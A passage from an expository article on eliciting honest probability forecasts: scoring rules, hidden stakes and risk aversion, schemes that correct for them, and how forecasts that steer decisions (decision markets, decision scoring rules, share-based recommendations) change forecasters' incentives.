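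An observer can also look at how preferences respond to news, which is the key element in Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. As long as the agent's stake stays the same, news shifts her betting odds and her true odds by the same factor, but this does not reveal her initial true odds. To find those, the observer needs more information, such as a publicly known frequency for each kind of evidence. Some of the practical schemes for recovering beliefs use this idea.

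The economist Jacques Drèze looked instead to agents who can influence what happens. Suppose the analyst can make the project more likely to succeed by working harder. A bonus for success motivates her in proportion to what money is worth to her if the project succeeds, and a fine for failure motivates her in proportion to what money is worth to her if it fails. Her initial estimate of the chance of success does not affect this comparison. If a small bonus of three dollars makes her work as hard as a fine of one dollar, a dollar is worth three times as much to her in failure as in success. If she also regards an even-money bet on success as fair, she must believe that success has a probability of 0.75, because success has to be three times as likely as failure to offset the difference in what a dollar is worth.

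Drèze accepted the odd consequence that an event has a precise subjective probability "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker." Baccelli disputes the "only". He argues that, under certain assumptions, choices can identify the beliefs of agents who do not maximise expected utility, even if those agents have no influence on events. This is of little help in designing scoring rules, because the standard theory of such rules is about agents who do maximise expected utility.

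An observer may also fail to notice that an agent has influence. Baccelli shows that if her actions change both how likely the worlds are and how much she values payoffs, the two changes can cancel, so that she chooses exactly like someone with fixed beliefs and no influence. A forecaster who can affect the outcome is also a risky source, because she may be able to earn her fee by making her forecast come true.

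### Belief as a fact about the mind

Others say that the difficulty comes from expecting choices to define belief. On this view, the wife's 10% is a fact about her state of mind, and her bets are evidence of it. Tsakas assumes throughout that such a belief exists and asks how to elicit it.

*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) supports this view by pointing to people whose choices do not fit expected utility theory. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices among gambles that no expected utility maximiser would make, and experiments have found that real people make them. Ramsey's method assigns these people no probabilities. Yet they seem to have probabilities, since they presumably use them to decide which gamble is better. This is a convincing argument against the claim that belief is only a pattern in choices, but it doesn't give an observer a new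 way to measure belief.

The obvious way to learn what someone believes is to ask. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, says that true probability makes sense only as a starting point of the theory, something people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Mrs. Smith, deciding whether to have the operation, would probably learn more by asking her husband for his professional opinion than by offering him bets. Asking without payment avoids any distortion the payment would have caused, but it also gives him no reward for thinking hard, and no reason to be frank if he would rather spare her feelings. Baccelli notes that economists prefer bets partly because they want the beliefs on which a person is prepared to act. Whether it is better to pay for a forecast or simply ask for one depends on how large the forecaster's stake is likely to be.

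### Working with the product alone

Another option is to give up on separating belief from stake. Choices determine the product of probability and utility in each world, up to the usual freedom in scaling utility. Baccelli credits Nau with concluding that if this product determines everything the agent will do, an observer interested only in her behaviour does not need to know how it divides into belief and value.

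Prices in financial markets also combine beliefs with stakes. Suppose investors believe that a slump has a probability of 0.2, and money is worth twice as much to them in a slump as in normal times. Weighting by the value of money turns their odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 2, or a probability of 1/3. Leaving interest aside, a contract that pays 100 in a slump will then cost about 33, although it pays only 20 on average. Economists call the 1/3 a *risk-neutral probability*, because it is the belief that would lead risk-neutral investors to set the same price. The name is a little misleading, since the real investors are not risk-neutral and do not believe that a slump has a probability of 1/3. Like the figures in the dollar and yen example, this tilted probability depends on the currency in which the contracts pay.

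The tilt in risk-neutral probabilities is an advantage for pricing. A bank can value any contract on the same worlds by averaging its payments with these probabilities, without knowing what anyone believes. Suppose the bank can pay 30 for a contract that pays 100 in a slump. It should buy, because it can sell the same payments for 33. If it used 0.2 as the probability of a slump, it would value the contract at 20 and refuse, even if that estimate were accurate.

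A decision-maker whose stakes are in the same proportion as the forecaster's can also use the tilted number as it stands, because it already contains the weights he would have applied. Suppose a charity is deciding how much food to store, and a meal matters twice as much to it in a slump. The market's 1/3 for a slump already gives the right weights, which are 1 on the slump and 2 on the other world. If the charity mistakes the 1/3 for a belief and doubles the weight on a slump, it will count the badness of a slump twice and give the two worlds equal weight.

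## Payment schemes meant to recover the true belief

The charity could use a tilted probability without correcting it, but an investor who wants to know what the analyst believes has to remove the tilt. No payment scheme can do that for every stake an agent might have, so each scheme has to assume something about the agent. The main proposals differ in which distortion they remove and how easily the investor could check the assumption.

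### Paying in lottery tickets

The usual remedy for risk aversion is to let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) describes the procedure. The investor picks a proper scoring rule and notes its lowest and highest possible scores. After the outcome, he computes the analyst's score and draws a number uniformly at random from that range. She wins the prize if the number is no higher than her score, and gets nothing otherwise.

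Under the quadratic rule, the sums she would have received in money become percentage chances of the prize. If she believes 0.75, an honest report gives her an overall chance of 81.25%, and a report of 0.5 gives her 75%. A cautious analyst might have taken a sure 75 in money, but a 75% chance of the prize is still a gamble. Whatever she reports, she ends up with the prize or with nothing, and her expected utility is

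u(0) + (chance of winning) × [u(prize) − u(0)].

The bracketed term is positive however cautious she is, and her report cannot change it. She therefore does best by maximising her chance of winning, which she does by reporting honestly.

The statistician Cedric Smith published this idea in 1961 and said he had adapted it from Savage, who later credited Smith. In 1987, Franklin Allen proposed a version with a more complicated random draw but, as Schlag and van der Weele point out, the same expected payoffs. Hossain and Okui called their 2013 version the binarized scoring rule. Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people treat the tickets as the theory predicts.

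Schlag and van der Weele also prove that the investor cannot recover the analyst's true belief by paying fixed sums of money. The investor knows neither the analyst's belief nor her utility function, and can base the analyst's pay on only one observed outcome.

Paying in lottery tickets doesn't correct for a prize that is worth more to the forecaster in one world than in another, so it barely helped the agent who has 400 or 100 depending on the world. The paralysed man's wife would still report a probability of 0.90 when her true belief is 0.10.

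### Paying for one task at random

Hedging between two paid tasks has a simpler cure. Take the agent who made a forecast and could also bet on the event at even odds, and who reported 0.50 even when she believed 0.70. Now suppose the experimenter tosses a coin afterwards and pays for only one of the two tasks. Her expected utility becomes

½ × (expected utility from the forecast) + ½ × (expected utility from the bet).

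Her report affects only the first term and her bet only the second, so she can't use either to hedge the other. With a belief of 0.70, she now reports about 0.62. The remaining gap comes from risk aversion about the score itself, which paying her in lottery tickets is meant to address.

*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), who found that when people face a sequence of tasks, paying for one chosen at random is the only scheme that gives the right incentives for a general class of preferences.

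The coin toss works only on stakes the experimenter controls. It determines whether he pays the bet, but the analyst's shares pay in full however the coin lands.

Paying for one task at random also fails when behaviour in one task changes the right answer in the other. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* describes a worry, raised by other economists, that someone asked how likely she is to pass a test could fail on purpose and forecast the failure. Suppose that passing earns 40, that she would pass half the time if she tried, and that the quadratic rule pays for the forecast. Trying earns her 20 on average from the test and 75 from an honest forecast, while failing deliberately earns nothing from the test and 100 from the forecast. Paying for one task at random halves all four numbers, so failing deliberately still earns more.

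### Correcting the report afterwards

Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009 to keep the ordinary scoring rule and correct the reports. The experimenter first asks for forecasts of events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls. Suppose the agent reports 0.62 for an event whose probability is 0.70. Repeating this for many probabilities gives a curve that links what she believes to what she reports. When she later reports 0.62 for the project, the experimenter uses the curve to convert that report back to a belief of 0.70.

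This method works even for people who don't follow expected utility theory. Many people act as if small chances were larger than they are. Such a person will misreport even under a rule that fits her utility function exactly, but the curve captures this habit along with her risk aversion. The curve will mislead if she treats the project's unknown chances differently from the known chances of dice.

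A hidden stake is a more serious problem. The agent with 400 or 100 has no stake in the dice, so when payments are tiny she reports their probabilities almost exactly. The experimenter concludes that she needs no correction and accepts her report of 0.20 for an event she thinks has an even chance. He could allow for the 400 and the 100 if he knew about them, so the method works only when stakes are absent or known.

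### Fitting the rule to known risk aversion

A designer who knows the agent's utility function can adjust the payments to correct for it. Liu and Saona trace a general method to a 2010 article by Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston. The designer takes a scoring rule that is proper for a risk-neutral agent, treats its scores as amounts of utility, and pays the sum of money that would give the agent that much utility.

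For exponential utility, Liu and Saona describe every proper rule. If θ is the agent's degree of risk aversion, the payment for a report r is

s(r, x) = −(1/θ) × log[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)],

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. G is any positive concave curve, meaning one that never bends upward, and g(r) is its slope at r. The bracket is the height, at 1 or at 0, of the line that touches the curve at her report. This is Savage's construction turned upside down, with a logarithm to convert utility back into money.

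Under the ordinary quadratic rule, the cautious analyst was indifferent between an honest report of 0.75 and a sure 75. A version of the rule fitted to her pays about 81 in success and 22 in failure for a report of 0.75, and about 49 in both worlds for a report of 0.5. If she believes 0.75, she values the gamble between 81 and 22 at a certain 57, so she clearly prefers the honest report to the sure 49. Each payment under the fitted rule is the sum she would accept in place of the matching lottery ticket for 100, so the rule gives her the same incentives as lottery tickets without running a lottery.

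But the designer has to get θ right. A risk-neutral analyst with the same belief of 0.75 would report about 0.97, because this rule corrects for risk aversion she doesn't have.

### When her risk aversion is unknown

Suppose the investor doesn't know θ and wants a money rule that is proper for every value of θ. Liu and Saona prove that he has only two options, apart from some freedom over what to pay for reports of exactly 0 or 1. He can make the payments independent of her report, or he can pay a fixed higher sum when the outcome she reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower sum when it doesn't.

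The proof begins with extremely cautious agents, who judge a report only by its worst payment. Every report between 0 and 1 must have the same worst payment, or these agents would all choose the report with the highest worst payment. If two reports have their worst payment in the same world, they must also pay the same in the other world, or every agent would prefer the one that paid more there. That leaves at most two contracts, one paying more in success and one paying more in failure. Extremely cautious agents switch between them at a belief of one half, and properness for everyone else then requires the two higher payments to be equal.

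The investor can therefore pay to learn which outcome the agent thinks is more likely, but not how likely she thinks it is, since beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same contract.

This crude contract can still be a good way to pay for research. In one of Liu and Saona's examples, research moves the analyst's belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, with equal probability. If the analyst gets 100 for naming the right outcome and nothing for the wrong one, a risk-neutral analyst would bear a research cost of up to 25. A mildly cautious analyst, who would accept a certain 41.5 in place of a 50% chance of 100, would bear up to 26.3. The figure falls towards zero for extremely cautious analysts.

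More generally, they look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to do research when every payment must lie within fixed limits. For two outcomes and a known θ, they find an optimal rule whose payments depend only on whether the report is above or below her prior belief. She loses nothing by reporting her exact belief, but any other report on the same side of her prior would pay her the same. An investor may therefore have to choose between encouraging as much research as possible and encouraging an exact report of what it found.

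Liu and Saona's model does not include stakes. If the cautious analyst also stands to gain 30 from the project's success, pay is worth half as much to her if the project succeeds as if it fails. Under the rule fitted to her risk aversion, she then reports 0.60 instead of 0.75. Under the crude contract, she says success is more likely than failure only if she gives it a probability above two thirds. An investor who knew about the 30 could double her reported odds of 1.5 to 1 to recover her true odds of 3 to 1.

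### Very large payments

*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni 1999) describes a mechanism meant to recover beliefs from agents whose stakes the experimenter can't see, and Jaffray and Karni proposed two more. Tsakas explains that Karni's mechanism and one of Jaffray and Karni's assume that utility has upper and lower limits, and that the beliefs they elicit approach the true belief as the payments grow without bound.

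To see how limits could help, suppose an agent's utility for total wealth w is w/(100 + |w|), which approaches 1 for huge gains and −1 for huge losses. She will receive a hidden 200 if an event happens, which she believes has probability 0.5. Her score sets her chance of gaining a fixed sum rather than losing it. If the sum is 100, the difference between gaining and losing it is worth a quarter as much to her when the event happens as when it doesn't, so she reports 0.20. At 300 she reports 0.47, and at 1,000 she reports 0.50 to two decimal places, because winning then brings her utility close to 1 and losing brings it close to −1, whether or not she has the 200.

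This works because the scale has the same length in both worlds. The paralysed man's wife values every sum of money 81 times as much if he recovers, so her scale is 81 times as long in that world, and raising the payments would not change her report. The experimenter can't infer the scale's length from her choices either, and so has to assume it. Savage made a similar assumption, that money has the same value in every world, but about ordinary sums rather than fortunes and ruin.

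Reports can also be slow to approach the true belief as the prize grows. Consider the agent with logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, who has 400 if the event happens and 100 if it doesn't. If her belief is 0.5, she reports 0.34 when paid in lottery tickets for a prize of 1,000, and still only 0.46 when the prize is a million. Tsakas objects that such schemes require either enormous sums or hypothetical payments, and adds that their inventors recognised this but saw no alternative at the time.

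Jaffray and Karni's other procedure first determines the agent's hidden wealth. If the experimenter knows that she has logarithmic utility, he can ask what fixed sum, paid only if the event happens, is as good to her as a coin toss for 100 or nothing, also paid only if it happens. Her belief doesn't affect the answer, because both offers depend on the same event. An answer of 47.2 means she will have 400 in that world, and an answer of 41.4 means 100. Once he knows her wealth in both worlds, he can correct her report. Tsakas considers this too restrictive, since many stakes are feelings about the outcome, and says eliciting the hidden payments takes a lot of data.

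### A test for the direction of misreporting

Sometimes it is enough to know who is exaggerating, and a test Tsakas designed in 2021 reveals this with one extra choice. The agent first makes a forecast and is paid for it in lottery tickets. She then chooses between two coin tosses, which combine the prize with an outside action that makes the event more likely. For a Democrat forecasting a Democratic victory, the prize might be $10,000 and the action a $10,000 donation to the campaign.

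| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Prize and donation | Neither |
| Option B | Prize only | Donation only |

Both options give her the prize half the time and the campaign its donation half the time. They differ only in whether the two come together. Let μ be her belief without the donation and μ̂ her higher belief with it. Let d₁ be the extra utility she gets from the prize if her candidate wins, and d₀ the extra utility if he loses. The prize is then worth μ̂d₁ + (1 − μ̂)d₀ to her when it comes with the donation and μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₀ when it comes without. Half the difference between these is the advantage of A over B:

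½ × (μ̂ − μ) × (d₁ − d₀).

The donation helps the candidate, so μ̂ − μ is positive, and she prefers A exactly when d₁ is larger than d₀. Her reported odds are her true odds multiplied by d₁/d₀, so her report is above her belief if she prefers A, below it if she prefers B, and equal to it if she is indifferent.

The experimenter can't tell from this choice how far she has strayed from her true belief. She would choose A whether the prize were worth 1.1 times or 81 times as much to her after a victory. Measuring the strength of her preference wouldn't be enough, because that strength also depends on how much she thinks the donation helps, which the experimenter doesn't know.

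The coin must be exactly fair, or she could pick whichever option made the donation more likely. The action must affect her only through its effect on the event. In another of Tsakas's examples, a young economist forecasts whether a top journal will publish her paper, and the experimenter could lobby the editor on her behalf. This would not work if she had ethical objections to lobbying. The experimenter must also pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, and toss the coin only if that task comes up. Otherwise the prospect of the donation could affect the forecast.

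Tsakas notes that the theorem holds even if the donation helps the candidate only marginally, but a real person may not respond to so small an effect. Suppose the Democrat believes 0.50, reports 0.80 because the prize is worth four times as much to her after a victory, and thinks the donation would raise the chance of victory to 0.51. Option A is better for her by only about 0.6% of the prize's average value to her, so she could easily choose B on a whim. The test would also miss a partisan who inflates her report only because she enjoys cheering for her candidate. The prize is worth the same to her whoever wins, so she would be indifferent between the options and seem honest.

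### Asking about a related event

Tsakas later found a way to recover the belief itself by asking for forecasts of a different event. Suppose the paralysed man is eligible for a trial of a promising drug, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and will otherwise get a placebo. The experimenter asks her for two forecasts of the probability that he received the drug, paying for one only if he recovers and for the other only if he stays paralysed. Money may be worth far more to her if he recovers, but in either case it is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so neither forecast is tilted.

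Say she reports 0.80 for recovery and 0.40 for continued paralysis. If P is her probability that he recovers in the trial, the two reports must average out to the known 50%:

0.80 × P + 0.40 × (1 − P) = 0.50.

This gives P = 0.25. She assigns a fifth of this probability, or 0.05, to his getting the placebo and recovering. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, her probability that he recovers without the drug is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

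The extra information required by the impossibility result comes from the known 50% and the assumption that she doesn't care about the treatment in itself. That assumption would fail if the drug had side effects, but it is far easier to defend than the claim that she doesn't care about her husband's recovery. Tsakas calls the treatment a proxy, compares it to an instrumental variable in statistics, and argues that one can essentially always construct a suitable proxy.

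The method needs a proxy strongly connected to the event. If the wife had reported 0.52 and 0.49, P would be one third. Lowering the second report to 0.48 would raise P to one half, so ordinary rounding could greatly distort the answer.

### Insurance before the news arrives

Robin Hanson's proposal is meant to recover the information behind an agent's belief, but not the full belief. It assumes a *common prior*, a set of probabilities that everyone shares before anyone learns anything new, and that the investor also knows. Before the agents receive their information, they play an insurance game. If they reach an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own strategy, they will afterwards treat lottery tickets as if the prize were worth the same in every world and their starting beliefs were the common prior. The investor then pays for forecasts in lottery tickets.

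The game can work even though the agent's stake remains. Her choices depend only on the product of her probability and the value of the prize in each world, and the equilibrium makes those products proportional to the prior probabilities. News then multiplies the products by the same factors as it would the prior. Suppose the prior chance of success is 0.5, and the analyst finds evidence that is three times as likely if the project is going to succeed. After the game, she reports 0.75. Without the game, if the prize were worth half as much to her in success as in failure, she would report 0.60.

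If the common prior is wrong, the report is wrong even if the analyst conveys her evidence perfectly. The agents also have to play the game before they know anything relevant, which rules out most experts who already follow the subject. An investor who knew the prior and could get the analyst's forecasts both before and after the news might not need the game. If her stake stays the same, it multiplies the odds in both forecasts by the same factor, so he could measure the change in her odds and apply it to the prior himself.

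All of these schemes assume that the agent doesn't care what anyone does with her forecast. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) proves that if she has a private stake in the decision, a scheme that elicits only her forecast can guarantee honesty only if the decision doesn't depend on that forecast. The comparison below therefore covers only forecasts that don't affect any decision.

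| Scheme | What it assumes | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | The prize is worth the same in every world | Tilt by the value of the prize |
| One task paid at random | Neither task affects the other's outcome | Risk aversion and all outside stakes |
| Correction from known probabilities | Stakes are absent or known | Tilt from hidden stakes |
| Rule fitted to risk aversion | Known utility function, no stake | Tilt from stakes, and error if the function is wrong |
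| Payment for naming the likelier outcome | No stake | Says only which side of one half; a stake moves the dividing line |
| Very large payments | Utility has limits, equally far apart in every world | Shrinks as payments grow |
| Inferring hidden wealth first | The stake is money, and choices reveal it | Tilt from feelings about the outcome |
| Tsakas's two coin tosses | An action that matters only through the event | Gives the direction of the error but not its size |
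| Tsakas's proxy | No stake in the proxy once the outcome is settled | Large errors if the proxy is weak |
| Hanson's insurance game | Known common prior, play before any news | Any error in the prior |

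## When the forecast decides what is done

The analyst can ignore a fixed gain only if her report doesn't affect whether she gets it. Suppose she forecasts the risk that a project will fail, and the investor approves the project if she reports a risk below 0.2. She believes the risk is 0.3. Approval would be worth 0.05 to her whether or not the project failed, on a scale where the quadratic rule pays at most 1.

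If she reports 0.3, the investor rejects the project and she expects a score of 0.79. If she reports just under 0.2, the error of 0.1 lowers her expected score by only 0.1², or 0.01, but the investor approves the project, which brings her 0.05, for a net gain of 0.04. She is risk-neutral, and pay is worth the same to her in every world, so neither hedging nor the tilt affects her report.

She would give the same report for any belief between 0.2 and about 0.42, the point at which the squared error reaches 0.05. Outside that range she reports honestly. The investor therefore can't tell a risk of 0.21 from one of 0.41. Even a small gain from approval matters, because the width of the range grows with the square root of the gain. If approval were worth a quarter as much to her, she would still hide risks of up to about 0.31.

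Larger payments help here, although they did nothing to reduce the tilt. If the investor multiplies the score by five, she will shade her report by at most 0.1, so he can lower his threshold to 0.1. When she believes the risk is between 0.1 and 0.2, she reports just under 0.1 and he approves. Above 0.2, shading would lose her more than she gains from approval, so she reports honestly and he rejects. He therefore approves exactly the projects with a risk below 0.2, even though some of the reports are false. Lovén and Tarkoma's overseer makes the same kind of correction by moving its approval threshold. But the investor has to know how much she gains from approval. If her gain were a quarter of what he thought, he would reject every project with a risk between 0.15 and 0.2.

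### Deducting what the decision is worth

Boutilier proposes charging the expert for her gain instead. The investor pays her an ordinary proper score and subtracts whatever his decision is worth to her:

payment = S(r, x) − b(d, x).

Here r is her report, x is the outcome, d is the decision he takes, and b(d, x) is the value of that decision to her in that outcome. She still receives b from the decision itself, so her total is S(r, x), and honesty is best because S is a proper score. In the example, the investor deducts 0.05 whenever he approves the project. Boutilier calls this kind of formula a compensation function and proves that every compensation function that makes honesty best has this form for some proper score S.

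The deduction can vary with the outcome. In one of Boutilier's examples, a division head gains influence if the company develops her product but loses power if the product then fails. The company would deduct her gain if the product succeeded and pay her extra if it failed.

The investor needs to know what each decision is worth to the expert in each world, in the same units as her pay. He can keep his threshold secret if he announces the score S and promises to deduct what his decision is worth to her, as long as she can check the decision afterwards. Secrecy without the deduction would weaken her incentive to misreport but not remove it, because she could still guess roughly where the threshold was.

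A large deduction may put her off forecasting. If approval were worth 2 to her, she would owe the investor at least 1 every time he approved, though he could add a flat fee to cover this. The cheapest way to ensure she is never worse off than under her favourite decision is to pay her only what she loses when he chooses another. In the original example, he would pay her 0.05 when he rejects the project and nothing when he approves it. She then gets 0.05 whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie but also no reason to do research. Adding a small quadratic score would give her a reason to do it. If her favourite decision always matched the investor's, the payment for her loss would be zero, so Boutilier recommends experts whose interests are either small or close to those of the decision-maker.

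The investor will rarely know her gain exactly. Boutilier assumes that the investor can place each value of b within a range of width δ, and shows that she can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting. If he always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ. Suppose he knows that rejection is worth nothing to her and that approval is worth between 0.04 and 0.06, and he deducts 0.05. He is wrong by at most 0.01, so she will misstate the risk by at most 0.1, and the riskiest project he could approve by mistake has a risk of about 0.3 instead of 0.42. If he deducts too much, she will exaggerate the risk of some projects that he should approve.

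Such mistakes occur near the threshold, where the investor is almost indifferent between approving and rejecting, so they cost him relatively little. He can also reduce them by choosing a scoring rule that penalizes errors more heavily around 0.2 than elsewhere. Compensation functions therefore still work when the investor knows the stake only roughly, and their errors grow gradually as his estimate of the stake gets worse.

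Boutilier also considers a decision-maker whose probability of approving changes smoothly with the report, and suggests that a sufficiently curved scoring rule would then restore honesty. Under the quadratic rule, some shading would remain because the rule barely penalizes very small errors. Suppose the chance of approval falls steadily from 1 at a reported risk of 0 to 0 at a reported risk of 0.4. An expert who gains 0.05 from approval then reports about 0.06 less than she believes. Because she shades by the same amount over most of the range, the investor can still tell a risk of 0.21 from one of 0.35, which he couldn't do with a sharp threshold. However, he has to approve some projects he would rather reject.

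When several self-interested experts revise a forecast in turn, Boutilier finds no way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to their number. In an ordinary market of this kind, each forecaster pays off the previous one, and the organiser pays only the last. But a self-interested expert may prefer to leave the current forecast alone if she likes the decision it would lead to, so the organiser has to pay her to correct it.

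### How a scoring rule creates its own stake

In Boutilier's model the decision doesn't affect the event. The chance of rain is the same whether the mayor books the park or the banquet hall, so the forecast can be checked either way. But often a decision-maker wants to know what each action would lead to, and will see the result of only one.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Suppose its expert believes solar has a 0.5 chance of making a profit and wind a 0.25 chance. She doesn't care which the company chooses. The company will choose whichever looks better and pay her by the quadratic rule for her forecast of that option.

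If she is honest, the company chooses solar and she expects a score of 0.75. If she claims that solar has only a 0.2 chance, the company chooses wind. Her forecast for wind is honest, so she expects 0.81, and nobody checks what she said about solar. Her lie halves the company's chance of a profit, but it raises her expected score because wind's probable failure is easier to predict than an outcome with even odds.

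The numbers come from a 2010 example by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. They also proved a general result, restated in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). If a single expert advises someone who always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that the decision-maker gets the best action and that the expert is honest about it. This is because every strictly proper rule comes from a curve whose shape gives an honest forecaster higher expected pay when the probabilities are extreme. The rule therefore gives her a stake in which action the company takes, worth about 0.06 in this example.

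Robin Hanson's original design for a decision market has the same flaw. It runs a separate market for each action and cancels trades on any action the decision-maker doesn't take. In an example from Chen and colleagues, market prices give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind, which cancels her trade, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the wind price to zero, the company chooses solar. She then expects to earn about 0.11 for correcting the solar price, and she loses nothing on wind because that trade is cancelled.

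### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the company choose at random, with every action getting some chance, and dividing the expert's score by the probability of the action it takes. If it gives the better-looking option a 95% chance and the other a 5% chance, it pays slightly more than the ordinary score for the likely option and 20 times the ordinary score for the unlikely one. For each action, the expert's expected pay is

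(chance of the action) × (score ÷ chance of the action) = score.

Her expected payment is therefore the same as if the company tried both options and paid her for both forecasts. If she forecasts honestly, she expects 0.75 + 0.81, or about 1.56, whichever option the company favours. She can't raise her expected payment by steering the choice, and any false forecast lowers it. This payment scheme is a *decision scoring rule*, because her payment depends on how the company chose as well as on her forecast and the outcome.

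In a decision market, every action must have some chance of being taken, because traders would otherwise have no reason to forecast its outcome accurately. There are a few exceptions when the company consults only one expert, but Chen and colleagues doubt that they matter in practice. The company can make the chance as small as it likes, but if it takes an action one time in a thousand, it has to multiply the payments for forecasts about that action by a thousand. It can choose the probabilities after reading the final forecast, provided the experts trust it to keep them all above zero and scale the payments to match.

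That trust may be hard to earn. Once the company has learned that wind is likely to fail, it still has to build the wind farm one time in 20, and it will be tempted to repeat the random draw. Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad actions, and adds that they may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each action.

The large payments are also awkward for an expert who is not risk-neutral. Paying in lottery tickets would remove the effect of risk aversion, but a chance of winning can't exceed 100%. If a perfect forecast of the unlikely option earned the prize for certain, a perfect forecast of the likely one would earn it only about 5% of the time. Even with perfect forecasts of both options, her overall chance of the prize would be only about 10%, and half of that would depend on the company choosing the unlikely option, which it does one time in 20. *Implementing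 Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that passes the organiser's risk to a risk-neutral third party. In Wang's version, traders buy and sell contracts, as in an ordinary prediction market, instead of submitting forecasts for scoring. They expect the same utility as under the corresponding scoring rule, but their actual payoffs can differ. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) also addresses how to run these markets with tradable contracts.

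The guarantee also applies only to each forecast taken separately. A trader who can trade several times may still gain by misleading other traders and correcting the price later, as in any prediction market.

Chen and colleagues assume that the experts have no preference between the actions, and their rule doesn't protect the company if an expert prefers one. Suppose the expert would gain 0.05 if the company chose wind. She could report about 0.375 for both options, with wind very slightly higher. The two errors of 0.125 would lower her expected score by about 0.03, but they would raise the chance of wind from 5% to 95%, which is worth 0.045 to her. The company could stop this by deducting 0.05 whenever it chose wind, which would cancel her gain exactly, as in Boutilier's model, but it would have to know about the gain.

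Other stakes do less harm. If the expert gets a bonus whenever the company makes a profit, whichever option it builds, she has a second reason to be honest, because an honest forecast gives the more profitable option its 95% chance of being chosen. If instead pay is worth three times as much to her when the company makes a profit, she triples the odds for both options, reporting 0.75 for solar and 0.5 for wind. The company still favours solar. This kind of distortion would mislead the company only if it compared the forecasts with a fixed threshold, such as refusing to build anything with less than a 0.6 chance of profit, or if there were more than two outcomes to weigh.

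### Asking for a recommendation

The company could instead ask the expert which option to choose and pay her a share of the profit. She would then want the best option to win, and the company could follow her advice every time without ever choosing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask how much else a payment scheme can get such an expert to reveal. They prove that if a scheme never rewards bad advice, the expected value of the action she recommends is the only thing about the outcome that it can strictly reward her for reporting truthfully.

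They illustrate this with the quadratic score. Suppose the best action could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, while a worse action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under their version of the rule, an honest forecast earns an expected score of 1/4 for the best action and 1 for the worse one, so an expert paid this way would recommend the worse action. Any reward for getting the spread of outcomes right creates the same problem on a smaller scale. However small the reward, it will decide her recommendation when two actions are close enough in value.

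The company can learn the expected value itself by selling her shares at a rising price. Suppose each share pays $1 for every million dollars of profit, and the price starts at zero and rises by $1 with each share she buys. If she recommends solar and expects a profit of $60 million, she will buy shares until the price reaches $60. She pays about $1,800 for 60 shares that she expects to return $3,600, a gain of about $1,800. If she expects only $40 million from wind, recommending it would earn her about $800. She therefore recommends solar, and the company can work out the profit she expects from the number of shares she buys. It can't tell whether she expects a steady $60 million or a 30% chance of $200 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every scheme of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares.

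Chen and colleagues found that a scheme can reward a full forecast for the recommended action if the decision-maker's preferences favour predictable outcomes in a particular way. A decision-maker who only wants the highest average profit doesn't have such preferences.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), avoids the limit by assuming that no two actions are too close in expected value. Suppose outcomes are valued on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than 0.1. It can pay the expert the value of the outcome plus one tenth of a strictly proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. Recommending a worse action lowers the first part of her expected pay by more than 0.1 and raises the second part by at most 0.1, even if that action is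 easier to predict. She therefore recommends the best action and gives an honest forecast of all its outcomes. The company still learns nothing reliable about the actions it rejects.

The company can outweigh an expert's private stake by selling her enough shares. An expert who would gain $1,200 from wind would recommend it, because that gain plus her $800 expected profit on the shares is more than the $1,800 she would expect to make on shares with solar. If the company sold her ten times as many shares at each price, recommending wind would cost her $10,000 in expected profit on the shares, and she would recommend solar. Even when the stake leads her to recommend the worse option, the company still gets an honest forecast for that option. She gets the $1,200 however many shares she buys, so she buys the number that matches her true forecast for wind.

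The problem is more serious if the expert has bet against the company. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no expert may be allowed to profit from the project's failure, which rules out the short-selling that ordinary markets permit. A bet she has made elsewhere causes the same problem. If she is already short 100 of the shares, she loses less by recommending wind than by recommending solar, and she would do better still by recommending an option certain to earn nothing.

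When there are several experts, it is also hard to reward the one who contributes most. A prediction market pays traders according to how far they move the price towards the truth. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that a scheme for recommendations generally can't pay experts this way, and that it may pay experts whose information turns out to be useless. They suggest paying each expert according to how valuable her kind of information seemed beforehand.

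Paying in shares requires the decision-maker to put a number on every outcome. That is easy when the outcome is profit, but much harder when it is the result of a medical treatment or a public policy. Hudson gives this as one reason to prefer forecasts, since the decision-maker can judge the predicted outcomes by whatever values he has.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the ordinary scoring rule and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster receives their own score for the chosen action minus the other's, so their payments always add up to zero. An action that is easy to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from steering the company towards it.

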